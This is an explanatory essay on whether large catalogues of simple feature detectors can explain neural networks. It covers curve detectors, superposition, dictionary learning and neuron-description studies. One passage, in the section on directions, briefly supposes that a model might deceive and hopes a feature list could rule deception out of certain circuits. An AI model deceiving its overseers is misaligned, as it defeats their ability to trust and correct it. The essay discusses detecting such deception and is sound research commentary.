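# Whether Many Simple Feature Detectors Can Explain Neural Networks at Scale

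## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the parts inside it. A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. An automatic training process adjusts the network's numerical settings, called weights, until the outputs are good. Anyone who has the weights can compute exactly what the network will produce for a given input without understanding why it produces that output.

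One way to study a neural network is to catalogue its parts. Researchers describe in a sentence the pattern each part responds to, then map how the parts feed into one another. A catalogue for a large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, could have millions of entries. How much of the model's behaviour would such a catalogue explain, and how much would it leave to a general theory of how networks learn?

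Opinion on this question shifted in late 2026. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that the parts of modern networks are far easier to read than most of the field had believed. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic had long aimed mainly to break models down fully into understandable components, but had turned over the past year towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

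### A detector for curves

The best-documented entry in any such catalogue is the family of curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes these detectors as units in an early layer that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds to curves at one orientation, and together the units cover all orientations.

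A unit might seem to detect curves when it actually detects something that tends to accompany them, so Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the units they studied detect curves. When they optimised an image to make a unit fire strongly, the result contained curves. The photographs that made the unit fire most contained curves at the expected angle. The unit responded strongly to artificial curves only near that angle, and responded little to straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated photographs, the unit for the next orientation began firing as the first one stopped. The weights leading into the unit implement a recognisable procedure for finding curves. The later units that use its output detect circles, spirals and other shapes that contain curves. When the researchers set the weights by hand, following their own account of the mechanism, the result behaved much like the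 original. They acknowledged that they could still have missed a rare second trigger.

### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

Most of the later argument concerns language models, which use a different design called the transformer. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Researchers call this list the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's starting values and everything the layers so far have added.

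Two kinds of layer alternate, each adding to the tokens' streams. Attention layers contain several attention heads, each of which takes information from one token's stream and adds it to another's. For example, a head can add information about a name to the stream of a later pronoun that refers to it. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers, work on each token's stream separately. The hidden units of an MLP layer are its neurons.

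A neuron does very little. Suppose the residual stream has only three numbers, and for the current token they are (2, −1, 3). The neuron has one input weight for each, say (1, 2, 0.5). It multiplies and adds:

$$2 \times 1 + (-1) \times 2 + 3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$$

The neuron then applies a fixed rule, called the nonlinearity, to the sum. The simplest version keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero, so 1.5 stays 1.5. The result is the neuron's activation, the amount by which it fires. The neuron also has a fixed list of output weights, say (0, 4, −2). It multiplies that list by its activation, giving (0, 6, −3), and adds the product to the stream, which becomes (2, 5, 0). For another token, with a stream of (−1, −1, 2), the sum is −2, the rule turns it into zero, and the neuron adds nothing. Whatever the text, a neuron can only add its activation times one fixed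 vector to the stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) put it in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

Many current models use a slightly more elaborate neuron with two sets of input weights. One set acts as a gate on the other, and the neuron's activation is the product of the two results. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) study neurons of this sort in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The activation can be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. One neuron can therefore do two different jobs, one for each sign. Cammarata counts these signs, or "poles", separately and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in one language model have a single main job.

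"Activation" can also mean the whole list of values at one layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that there is no particular reason to expect each number in the residual stream to mean something on its own. An engineer could rotate the stream's coordinates, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model that behaves identically. Neurons are different because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron's value separately, so a rotation would change the result. That makes neurons the obvious first candidates for a catalogue. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons have written to the stream for each number it holds.

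### Features, detectors and circuits

A feature is a pattern or property that a network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or the fact that a passage is in French. Olah and colleagues identify features with directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. The simplest direction puts all the weight on one neuron, but a weight of 6 on one neuron and 8 on another also defines a direction. Researchers disagree about whether directions are the right notion. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that pushes a language model towards four different tasks depending on how strongly it is added. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that one direction stands for one concept.

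A feature detector is a unit that responds to one describable pattern. It may be a neuron in the original network or a unit in a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, that researchers train on the original network's activations.

Some neurons do not fit that description. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether the three shared some subtle likeness, and found that the neuron responds separately to whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. A unit like this is called polysemantic, and a unit with only one meaning is called monosemantic. Polysemantic units are a problem mainly because they make connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, too many to consider one at a time. The essay's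 explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Cammarata, its second author, now thinks that explanation was wrong.

Deciding whether a neuron is polysemantic is harder than the cat-and-car case suggests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires both for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for one about the fourth Gospel (John). The neuron seems polysemantic if judged by its inputs alone, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John".

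A circuit is a set of units and connections that together produce a particular behaviour. In InceptionV1, each curve detector takes input from cruder curve detectors in the previous layer. The weights between a crude detector and a full one at the same angle form a five-by-five grid in which the positive weights lie along a curve. Crude detectors at a similar angle excite the full detector at every point along the curve, and those at the opposite angle inhibit it. A larger circuit, four layers deep, recognises dogs' heads. It has one pathway for heads facing left and a mirrored one for heads facing right. These pathways inhibit each other, and both feed units that respond to a head facing either way.

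In a transformer, neurons in different layers are connected only through the residual stream, so their connections are harder to see, but one can still calculate them. The neuron in the example above has output weights of (0, 4, −2). If a neuron in a later layer has input weights of (1, 1, 0), multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 4, so when the earlier neuron fires at 1.5, it adds 6 to the later neuron's sum. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. They applied the idea to small models with attention layers but no MLP layers, and reported much less success with MLPs.

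### Three claims, and a model taken from biology

*Zoom In* sums up its programme in three claims. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks, and that researchers can study and understand them rigorously. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can understand just as rigorously. The third, which the essay calls universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

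Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative. They modelled them on three claims that the physiologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong. The third of Olah and colleagues' own claims, universality, had the least support. They had found curve detectors, and units that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, in four families of image network, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They thought the programme could continue even without universality. If universality holds strongly, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features and use it across networks. If it fails, they must pick a few important models, study each from scratch, and hope that the models stop changing every year.

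The comparison with biology also determines what counts as a result. At the time, much interpretability research judged a method by its benchmark scores, as in engineering, or by whether it helped people, as in the study of user interfaces. Olah and colleagues proposed studying a network as a biologist studies an organism, by making claims about it that could turn out false. A claim about a circuit meets that standard, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what editing the weights will change. However, such claims cover only a tiny part of the network. Olah and colleagues hoped that statements about a whole model's behaviour could be broken down into statements about circuits, but they did not demonstrate this.

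The analogy is loose in one respect. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call interpretability a strange natural science because it studies artificial, mathematical objects that researchers can measure exactly, with experiments they can repeat perfectly. A biologist with the same access would know every reaction in every cell. Yet these low-level facts are not enough to understand a network, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the variables needed to understand it are generally not neurons. Researchers have to posit these variables and then look for them, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

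General theory, by contrast, seeks a few laws that hold across neural networks as a class, usually about how training proceeds and about averages over the whole system. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call the theory they expect "learning mechanics". They compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Knowledge of such laws can be nearly independent of knowledge of individual detectors. A law relating a network's error to its size could be accurate without referring to curve detectors, and a perfect list of InceptionV1's detectors would not let us predict the error of a network ten times as large. Simon and colleagues deliberately leave out most of the detail that a catalogue records, arguing that a map as detailed as the world would be of little use. They expect learning mechanics and mechanistic interpretability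 to support each other.

### Five claims in one

The idea that many simple detectors can explain a neural network combines several claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another. For example, a network might contain 10,000 flawless detectors that together account for only a tenth of what it does. The separate claims are as follows.

1. Researchers can describe the detectors one by one. A good description lets someone predict when the unit will fire on new inputs. Words may be too coarse for this even when the unit is perfectly orderly: *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) notes that GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1, has several floppy-ear detectors that differ in the droopiness and length of the ear and in what surrounds it, and "floppy ear" fits them all.

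2. Together, the detectors cover most of what the network computes. This is a claim about the remainder: the units without a description, the weak activations that a description does not fit, and whatever the network does that no list of units captures. Even for the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues reported many small incoming weights whose role they did not understand.

3. The connections between detectors account for the network's behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace circuits through ordinary MLP neurons and find that these give as sparse a set of parts as sparse autoencoders do. How much a circuit explains depends on the standard. A proposed circuit may reproduce the model's outputs, or it may also match the model's intermediate steps, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept only the stricter test as showing that an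 explanation fits the model.

4. All this holds in large models. InceptionV1 is tiny by current standards. Cammarata reports similar results in language models with up to trillions of weights, but size can cut both ways. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to hold their loss, a measure of prediction error, within 2.9% of normal. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. A larger model may be tidier in proportion and still leave far more to read.

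5. Researchers can do it without a general theory. Cataloguing rests on an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism: the procedures that networks learn, where they generalise to new cases, are ones that humans can understand. They regard it as a conjecture, and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if it is false. A catalogue can support the conjecture for the networks someone has already examined. To know in advance that it will hold for the next one, researchers would need some account of why training produces readable parts at all, and that is a question about learning in general.

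## How many features a network can hold, and what a list of them could explain

A complete catalogue of features would have as many entries as the network has neurons if every neuron stood for one feature, but it could be much longer if features overlap, as the superposition hypothesis holds. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) is the standard demonstration that this can happen. The researchers trained networks on artificial data so that they knew every feature in advance.

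### A network small enough to solve

The input to the toy model is a list of n numbers, x, one for the strength of each feature. With probability S a feature is absent and its number is zero. Otherwise it takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze these n numbers into a smaller set of m numbers and then recover the originals. It uses one table of weights, W, in which column i is the direction for feature i:

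$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

Here h is the compressed vector and b is an adjustable offset for each feature. ReLU is the simple nonlinearity from the earlier neuron example, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of WᵀW is the inner product of two feature directions (multiply them entry by entry and add). It records how much one feature leaks into the reading of another. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, where the importance I sets how much an error on each feature costs:

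$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. Let W be (1, −1), so the features point in opposite directions. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, then h is 1 and the two readings are 1 and −1. The ReLU turns these into 1 and 0, which is correct. If both features are present at strength 1, they cancel, h is 0, and the network outputs 0 for both.

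The alternative is to give the whole dimension to one feature and drop the other. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the two options for features that are either 0 or 1 and are present with probability p. Dropping a feature gives an average squared error of p. Sharing the dimension gives 2p², because it fails only when both features are present, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 with dropping, which is 50 times larger.

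The ReLU makes this possible. Without it, the reading of −1 would count as an error every time the first feature appeared, and Elhage and colleagues show that a linear model never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. With the ReLU, negative leaks cause no error as long as only one feature is active, and a slightly negative offset removes small positive leaks too. Most of the remaining error comes from features that occur together, which seldom happens when features are rare.

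The trained networks behaved accordingly. Each had two dimensions in which to store five features of differing importance. When trained on dense inputs, the network gave one dimension to each of the two most important features and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. In a separate experiment, 40 neurons learned to approximate the absolute values of more than 40 sparse features, so shared neurons can be used for computation as well as storage.

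Several outside researchers replicated the basic results, but Elhage and colleagues were very unsure how much would carry over to real networks, and suspected that the neat shapes were partly a quirk of the toy model. The experimenters also built the inputs from a long list of separate, sparse features. The results show that training can pack such a list into a small space, but we can't conclude from them that language is made up of features like these.

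### How much room a real layer has

The residual stream of a mid-sized language model is often a vector of 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 directions in that space can be exactly at right angles, but far more can be nearly so. The squared inner product of two random directions of length 1 averages 1/4,096, so a typical inner product is 1/64, or about 0.016.

Suppose that 100 features are active on a token, each with strength 1, and that the next layer checks for another feature, which is absent. The reading should be 0. Each active feature adds a leak of about 1/64, positive or negative at random, so the leaks mostly cancel. The typical total grows with the square root of their number:

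$$\sqrt{100} \times \frac{1}{64} = \frac{10}{64} \approx 0.16$$

A feature that is present would read about 1, but a network with a million features has to tell present from absent a million times per token. If it counts any reading above 0.5 as a detection and the noise follows a bell curve, it makes nearly 700 false detections per token, against 100 real ones. A threshold of 0.75 cuts the false detections to about one, but then the network misses about 5% of the features that are present. Training can improve on random directions, for instance by putting features that often occur together at right angles, as some of the toy models did.

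These are averages. If all 100 leaks had the same sign, they would add up to about 1.6, more than the signal. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) asked for a guarantee that a linear reading of every feature stays within a fixed error for every combination of up to k active features. They proved that, up to constant factors, k² log n dimensions are enough for n features, and that (k²/log k) log(n/k) are necessary. With a million random directions, 4,096 dimensions and an allowed error of 0.5, their proof covers only four active features at a time.

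Because n appears only inside a logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions if k stays fixed. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) also derives an exponential capacity, which depends on the ratio of dimensions to active features. But k might grow with n. If each feature has a fixed chance of appearing, doubling the number of features doubles the number active per token. On that assumption, Elhage and colleagues find that the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, though the multiplier is larger for rarer features.

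A network also has to compute its features, which takes more neurons than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit about networks of fixed depth and precision that must be able to compute any member of certain families of simple logical functions. With m neurons per layer, such a network can produce at most about m²/log m outputs. For 4,096 neurons, that is one or two million, ignoring constant factors, which are unknown. A network specialised for one set of functions might exceed this limit, but the result suggests that the exponential figures greatly overstate how many computed features a catalogue would need to list.

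### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. But neurons can also respond to several features when the layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. For example, two neurons could represent two features with directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, but the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees would give each feature its own axis.

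For this reason Shi and colleagues define superposition without mentioning neurons. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover all of them to a stated accuracy. They also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Some neurons still became polysemantic because the random starting weights happened to favour the same neuron for two features, and either noise or a training penalty that encourages sparse activations kept them together.

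Researchers therefore cannot work out how many features a network has by counting its polysemantic neurons. If the features are only rotated relative to the neurons, there are no more features than neurons, and a change of coordinates would separate them. If the features are in superposition, researchers have to find a longer list of overlapping directions, which is much harder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and Cammarata disputes that these models' neurons are polysemantic enough to require that explanation.

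### Some directions, or all of them

"Toy Models of Superposition" defines a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Elhage and colleagues admitted that this was slightly circular, and it also assumes that what a network does divides into such properties. They had found it hard to define a feature. If any function of the input counted, a mixture of cat and car would be as good a feature as cat. Counting only properties that people understand would leave out chemistry that nobody has discovered yet, which a network that predicts protein structures might use.

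Sceptics within interpretability distinguish a weak hypothesis from a strong one. The weak hypothesis, that networks represent some of the things they compute as directions, has good evidence behind it. In a well-known example, taking the vector a language model assigns to "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The strong hypothesis is that networks represent everything they compute as directions, and that someone could state the meaning of each direction on its own. A complete list of directions would be a complete description of the network only if the strong hypothesis were true.

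Elhage and colleagues hoped that a list of every feature might make it possible to show that no feature connected with deception takes part in certain circuits. Under the weak hypothesis, this would prove little, because deception might depend on something that isn't on the list.

The methods that find features look for directions, so finding even ten thousand features supports only the weak hypothesis and leaves open how much the network does by other means. For example, a chess program that searches thousands of continuations may pick the better of two moves as a result of the whole search, without storing the reason anywhere. A value like the counter in a computer program's loop poses a different problem, because it has an exact job but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. Such a value could well be a direction, but a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate it would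 struggle to describe it. Some features also seem to need several dimensions.

A longer list is not always better, either. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes using three colours and three shapes. Six entries can describe them, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger dictionary could instead learn nine entries, one for each combination such as "red triangle", and would then no longer show that colour and shape vary separately. With no limit on its size, the dictionary could have one entry for every text it was trained on.

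### Readable features that do not add up

Garg and colleagues split the idea that features are directions into two claims. Linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the activation's entries gives a feature's strength. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Their bounds show that a network can have linear representation without linear accessibility, since nonlinear readings need fewer dimensions, roughly k log(n/k). The reverse case matters more for a catalogue of features, because every feature can be read linearly even if the features do not add up to the activation.

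Imagine a part of a network that stores two properties of animals, size and furriness, as the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Elephants are large and nearly hairless, so the network represents them as (0.8, −0.6). On a text about an elephant the activation is (0.8, −0.6), and linear readings give:

- size: 0.8
- furriness: −0.6
- elephant: 0.8 × 0.8 + (−0.6) × (−0.6) = 1

All three features can be read from the activation. The elephant direction alone rebuilds the activation, and so do the two properties together. But if a dictionary contains all three, each at its correct strength, they add up to (1.6, −1.2), twice the true activation.

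With only two properties, the animal features would interfere with each other. For example, a bear feature at (0.8, 0.6) would read 0.28 on the elephant text. With 50 properties and 1,000 animals, the typical interference falls to about 1/√50, or 0.14, but the problem with the sum remains. A dictionary that has to reconstruct the activation can list either the animals or the properties at their true strengths, but not both.

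A dictionary of animals and a dictionary of properties each make some circuits hard to read. Suppose one circuit looks up facts about elephants, and another uses size to work out whether something fits through a door. With a dictionary of animals, the elephant circuit has one input, but the door circuit has 1,000 small ones. With a dictionary of properties, the door circuit is simple, but the elephant circuit needs 50 inputs. Listing both animals and properties at half strength rebuilds the activation correctly, but makes both circuits messy.

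If a circuit reads the elephant direction and stores facts under it, an explanation of the circuit has to include that direction. This holds even though the network may have only a bundle of properties and no real concept of an elephant, since it could not represent an elephant separately from its usual size and skin. The example is a thought experiment, and it is unknown how common such arrangements are in real networks.

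Mathematics can sometimes single out one dictionary as the best. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes that each activation is exactly a sum of a few features from some original dictionary, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. A dictionary is efficient if no other is smaller without needing more entries per input, or needs fewer entries per input without being larger. Under these assumptions, any efficient dictionary other than the original must use at least twice as many features for some inputs. In the example, this favours the animals, since one entry replaces 50. But the door circuit would be no easier to follow, because an efficient way to describe activations need not match the way the network uses them.

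### The argument from size

Even a list of the right features might fail because there is too much to explain. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, note that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes. Researchers want a detailed explanation that is still short enough for a person to grasp, perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model itself could probably be far smaller. Compressing a model's behaviour into its main features loses the unusual cases, where the risks often are. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from high-level patterns, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without tracking every molecule.

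This argument is convincing against short explanations of everything a model does, but weaker against a long catalogue. Suppose the catalogue has ten million entries, each with a 100-byte description and 100 connections that take 10 bytes each. It would take up 11 gigabytes, about 1% of the size of a one-terabyte model. A person reading one entry a minute, eight hours a day, would need 57 years to finish it. But a computer could search it in moments, and the explanation of a single output might involve only a few dozen entries.

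The argument still has some force. If 11 gigabytes reproduced everything that a terabyte of weights does, the model would be about 90 times larger than it needed to be. Either models are highly redundant or the catalogue leaves a great deal out. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves cite evidence that models often keep most of their overall behaviour when whole layers are removed, which suggests redundancy. They take this as a sign that individual components reveal little, but it also means that there is less to explain than a model's size suggests, at least for typical behaviour. Rare cases could still depend on the removed layers.

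A catalogue that sorts a model's weights into labelled parts might take up more space than the model and still let people look things up. Its usefulness then depends on which questions a search can answer. It is easy to list every entry that mentions passwords, but hard to find out whether any input could make the parts combine into something dangerous, since ten million entries already form about 50 trillion pairs. Good labels might narrow that search, but people would still need to do it.

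In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to the related worry that faithful explanations become useless as systems grow more complex. Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists have not given up on living things. This is a reason to expect progress, which Potts grants may take different methods from today's, but it does not resolve the point about length.

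### When a list explains something

A catalogue of features can be accurate without explaining anything. For example, a table listing the network's output for every text in its training set would be correct, but it wouldn't help anyone predict the output for a new text. Requiring correct predictions on new inputs, which is already the test for a single description, rules out such a table. The description of the connections must pass the same test, so that someone can use it to predict what the network will do once the units fire.

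Compression is another possible standard. It also rules out the table, but it is too weak on its own, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. Control is also too weak on its own. If changing an entry changes the output as the catalogue predicts, the entry probably describes a real cause, but people can steer a model's behaviour without knowing why their method works.

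Shi and colleagues divide claims about features more finely, into six levels:

| Level | What someone has to show |
|---|---|
| Representation | The activation carries some information about the feature |
| Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder recovers the feature accurately |
| Identification | The method finds the feature's own direction |
| Substitution | The network behaves the same with the rebuilt activation in place of the original |
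| Causal use | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed route |
| Faithfulness | The account predicts the effects of changes that it was not fitted to |

They warn that success at one level does not guarantee success at the others. A decoder may read features accurately while the directions behind them remain unidentified. In one theoretical analysis they cite, for example, a sparse autoencoder's best solution matches the true features only under strict conditions on sparsity. A rebuilt activation can also preserve behaviour without revealing how the network produces it.

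The animal example shows how much these levels can differ. A dictionary of animals and a dictionary of properties would both pass the substitution test, because both rebuild the activation exactly. Suppose someone increases the size value on the elephant text and wants to know what the door circuit will do. The answer is easy to work out with the dictionary of properties, because the edit changes only one entry. In the dictionary of animals, the same edit slightly changes the entries for dozens of species, and the only practical way to learn its effect would be to run the network.

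## Studies of individual neurons

The elephant example used two imaginary dictionaries, but a real network already has a set of units, its neurons, which researchers can examine before they train anything else. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), one of the most thorough studies of this kind, examines ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1.

### Ten neurons in several months

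The seven arguments for curve detectors given earlier summarise this study and its sequel. The hardest claim to test is that the neurons have no important second function, because one might appear only in weak or rare activations. For one neuron, Cammarata took more than 800 images, in equal numbers from every level of activation, and sorted them by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. There were four groups: a curve at the neuron's preferred angle, an imperfect curve, no curve, and a curve turned more than 45 degrees away. The groups separated cleanly by activation, and the images that activated the neuron strongly were nearly all curves.

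The neuron rarely fires strongly, though. It fires on 11% of image patches, usually weakly, and there are so many weak activations that most patches labelled as curves probably activate it weakly or not at all. The researchers therefore weighted each activation by its size, so that 90 activations of strength 10 count as much as 900 of strength 1. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output. The researchers attributed the rest to misfires on noisy images and to faint curves that Cammarata had missed. When they visualized what in the previous layer had caused the firing, many of the "no curve" images turned out to contain subtle curves. Their explanation may be right, but the evidence for the hidden curves comes from the network's own earlier detectors, so it is not an independent check.

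Tracing the causes dealt more convincingly with another problem, which is that the images that activate a neuron most can suggest the wrong label. Many of this neuron's top images were clocks, and someone who looked only at these might have called it a clock detector. The trace showed that the curved edge was responsible. Plain drawings of curves confirmed this, raising the neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Drawings of sharp corners activated it less, but the activation rose as the researchers rounded the corner. However, changes of angle or curvature that a person can barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. The label "curve at this angle" therefore predicts roughly when the neuron fires, but is much worse at predicting how strongly.

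*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared hand-built curve detectors with the original neurons on drawn curves of many radii and angles, and found that their responses were close. This is a demanding test, because a working detector can't be built from a vague description. But the comparison used only curves, so it would not reveal whether the original neurons have a second function that they rarely perform.

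The researchers expected to spend a week on the ten neurons but spent months. They thought anyone could grasp the basics of a neuron family at a glance and that only the details took so long. Still, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, has 458,752 neurons. At ten neurons a month, studying them all with the same care would take about 3,800 years.

### How researchers came to give up on neurons

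In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe neurons in the older GPT-2, and then to predict from each description when the neuron would fire. Cammarata recalls that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by their most generous measure. In the same year, researchers at Anthropic rated neurons in a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field turned to learned dictionaries.

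A low score can also come from a poor description. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, had a language model write several descriptions for each neuron and kept the one that best predicted its activations. One Llama neuron fired on a shareholder notice in capitals, a Russian sentence about data sets, an Italian one about black holes and a software bug report. In the published example, four of the five descriptions, including official documentation and mentions of stability, scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth, a list of word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB", scored 0.86. With one attempt instead of five, the researchers would probably have recorded the neuron as having no clear pattern.

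The scores are correlations between predicted and actual activations, so a perfect description would score 1. Choi and colleagues described every neuron in the model, at about five cents each or roughly $21,000 in all. On a sample that people had also described by hand, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. A correlation of 0.61 explains about 37% of the variation, which is far better than the 2023 results suggested but still leaves most of it unexplained. People did no better, which suggests that either short descriptions are too coarse for these neurons or the neurons have further functions.

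Each description was also based mainly on the texts that activated the neuron most. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that a behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker activations, which the descriptions might not cover. The same problem arose with the curve detector's other 45%.

### Two famous examples, read again

The cat-and-car neuron gave the field its standard picture of a polysemantic unit. Cammarata now regards that picture as an error. According to 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, the new reading is that the neuron detects V shapes. It fires for the pointed face of a fox, a jet of flame, the spray from a fireboat and the tapering front of a car. Round things such as faces, balls and wheels push its value the other way. (InceptionV1's neurons output zero for any negative sum, so here the negative pole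 refers to the sum before that step.)

The old reading relied heavily on images optimised to make the neuron fire. InceptionV1 was trained on many photos of cats and dogs, and Cammarata argues that the optimisation therefore added whiskers and fur, which raised the activation but were not what the neuron is for. The new images came from settings that kept the optimisation close to the way real photographs activate the network. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* describes an earlier experiment that had already cast some doubt on optimised images. People looked at optimised images for a neuron, then at two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and had to say which copy would activate the neuron more. They were right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

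The V-shape interpretation does not yet explain why the neuron also responds to furry legs, as Olah and colleagues found. Researchers used drawn curves to settle what curve detectors respond to, and drawn Vs could settle the question for this neuron. If it detects Vs, it should fire for two plain lines that form a V, with no fur or headlights, and it should respond much less to a cat's eyes and whiskers when the outline of the face is hidden.

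The other famous example is a circuit in InceptionV1. A neuron in one layer detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no pure car detector, and the car neuron instead feeds several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues interpreted this as superposition. They reasoned that cars and dogs rarely appear together, so a network could store "car" as a combination of dog neurons and recover it later, freeing a neuron for something else.

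Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace and cut the connections. According to 高, the team says the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, such as a dog's face or the front of a car. The neurons looked like dog detectors because the optimised images drifted towards dogs, which far outnumber cars in the training data. The neurons' signal then feeds separate circuits for recognising cars and dogs.

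Relabelling a neuron always involves some judgement, but another of Cammarata's arguments depends on it much less. Storing a car in a combination of neurons is useful only if a later part of the network reads that combination, and Cammarata reports that none does. Anyone can check this in the weights. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit with the structure superposition would require. We can't infer from one misread circuit how common superposition is in other networks, but this circuit introduced the idea.

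### Neurons that grow

Many neurons respond to a strange assortment of things. Cammarata attributes this to what the essay calls recursive generalization, not to neurons packing unrelated things together. During training, a neuron extends from what it already detects to something nearby, then from there to something else nearby. A neuron in a language model that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". 高 gives an example from vision, a neuron that begins by detecting rapeseed flowers and extends to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think them unrelated.

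This is only partly helpful for a catalogue. Each step makes sense in hindsight, but nobody who read the entry "detects *iy*" would predict that the neuron fires for "do it yourself". The entry has to list the derived meanings, or readers have to know how the neuron acquired them. Readers do have a better idea of where to look for further meanings than they would if the meanings were packed together arbitrarily.

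Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features that help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret in the original, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version. Better tools therefore do not account for the whole change, and Cammarata accepts that retraining the original design still produces messy deep layers. He attributes this to design faults that made those layers overflow. Even there, the least readable neurons he followed through training had spread into neighbouring territory rather than picking things up at random.

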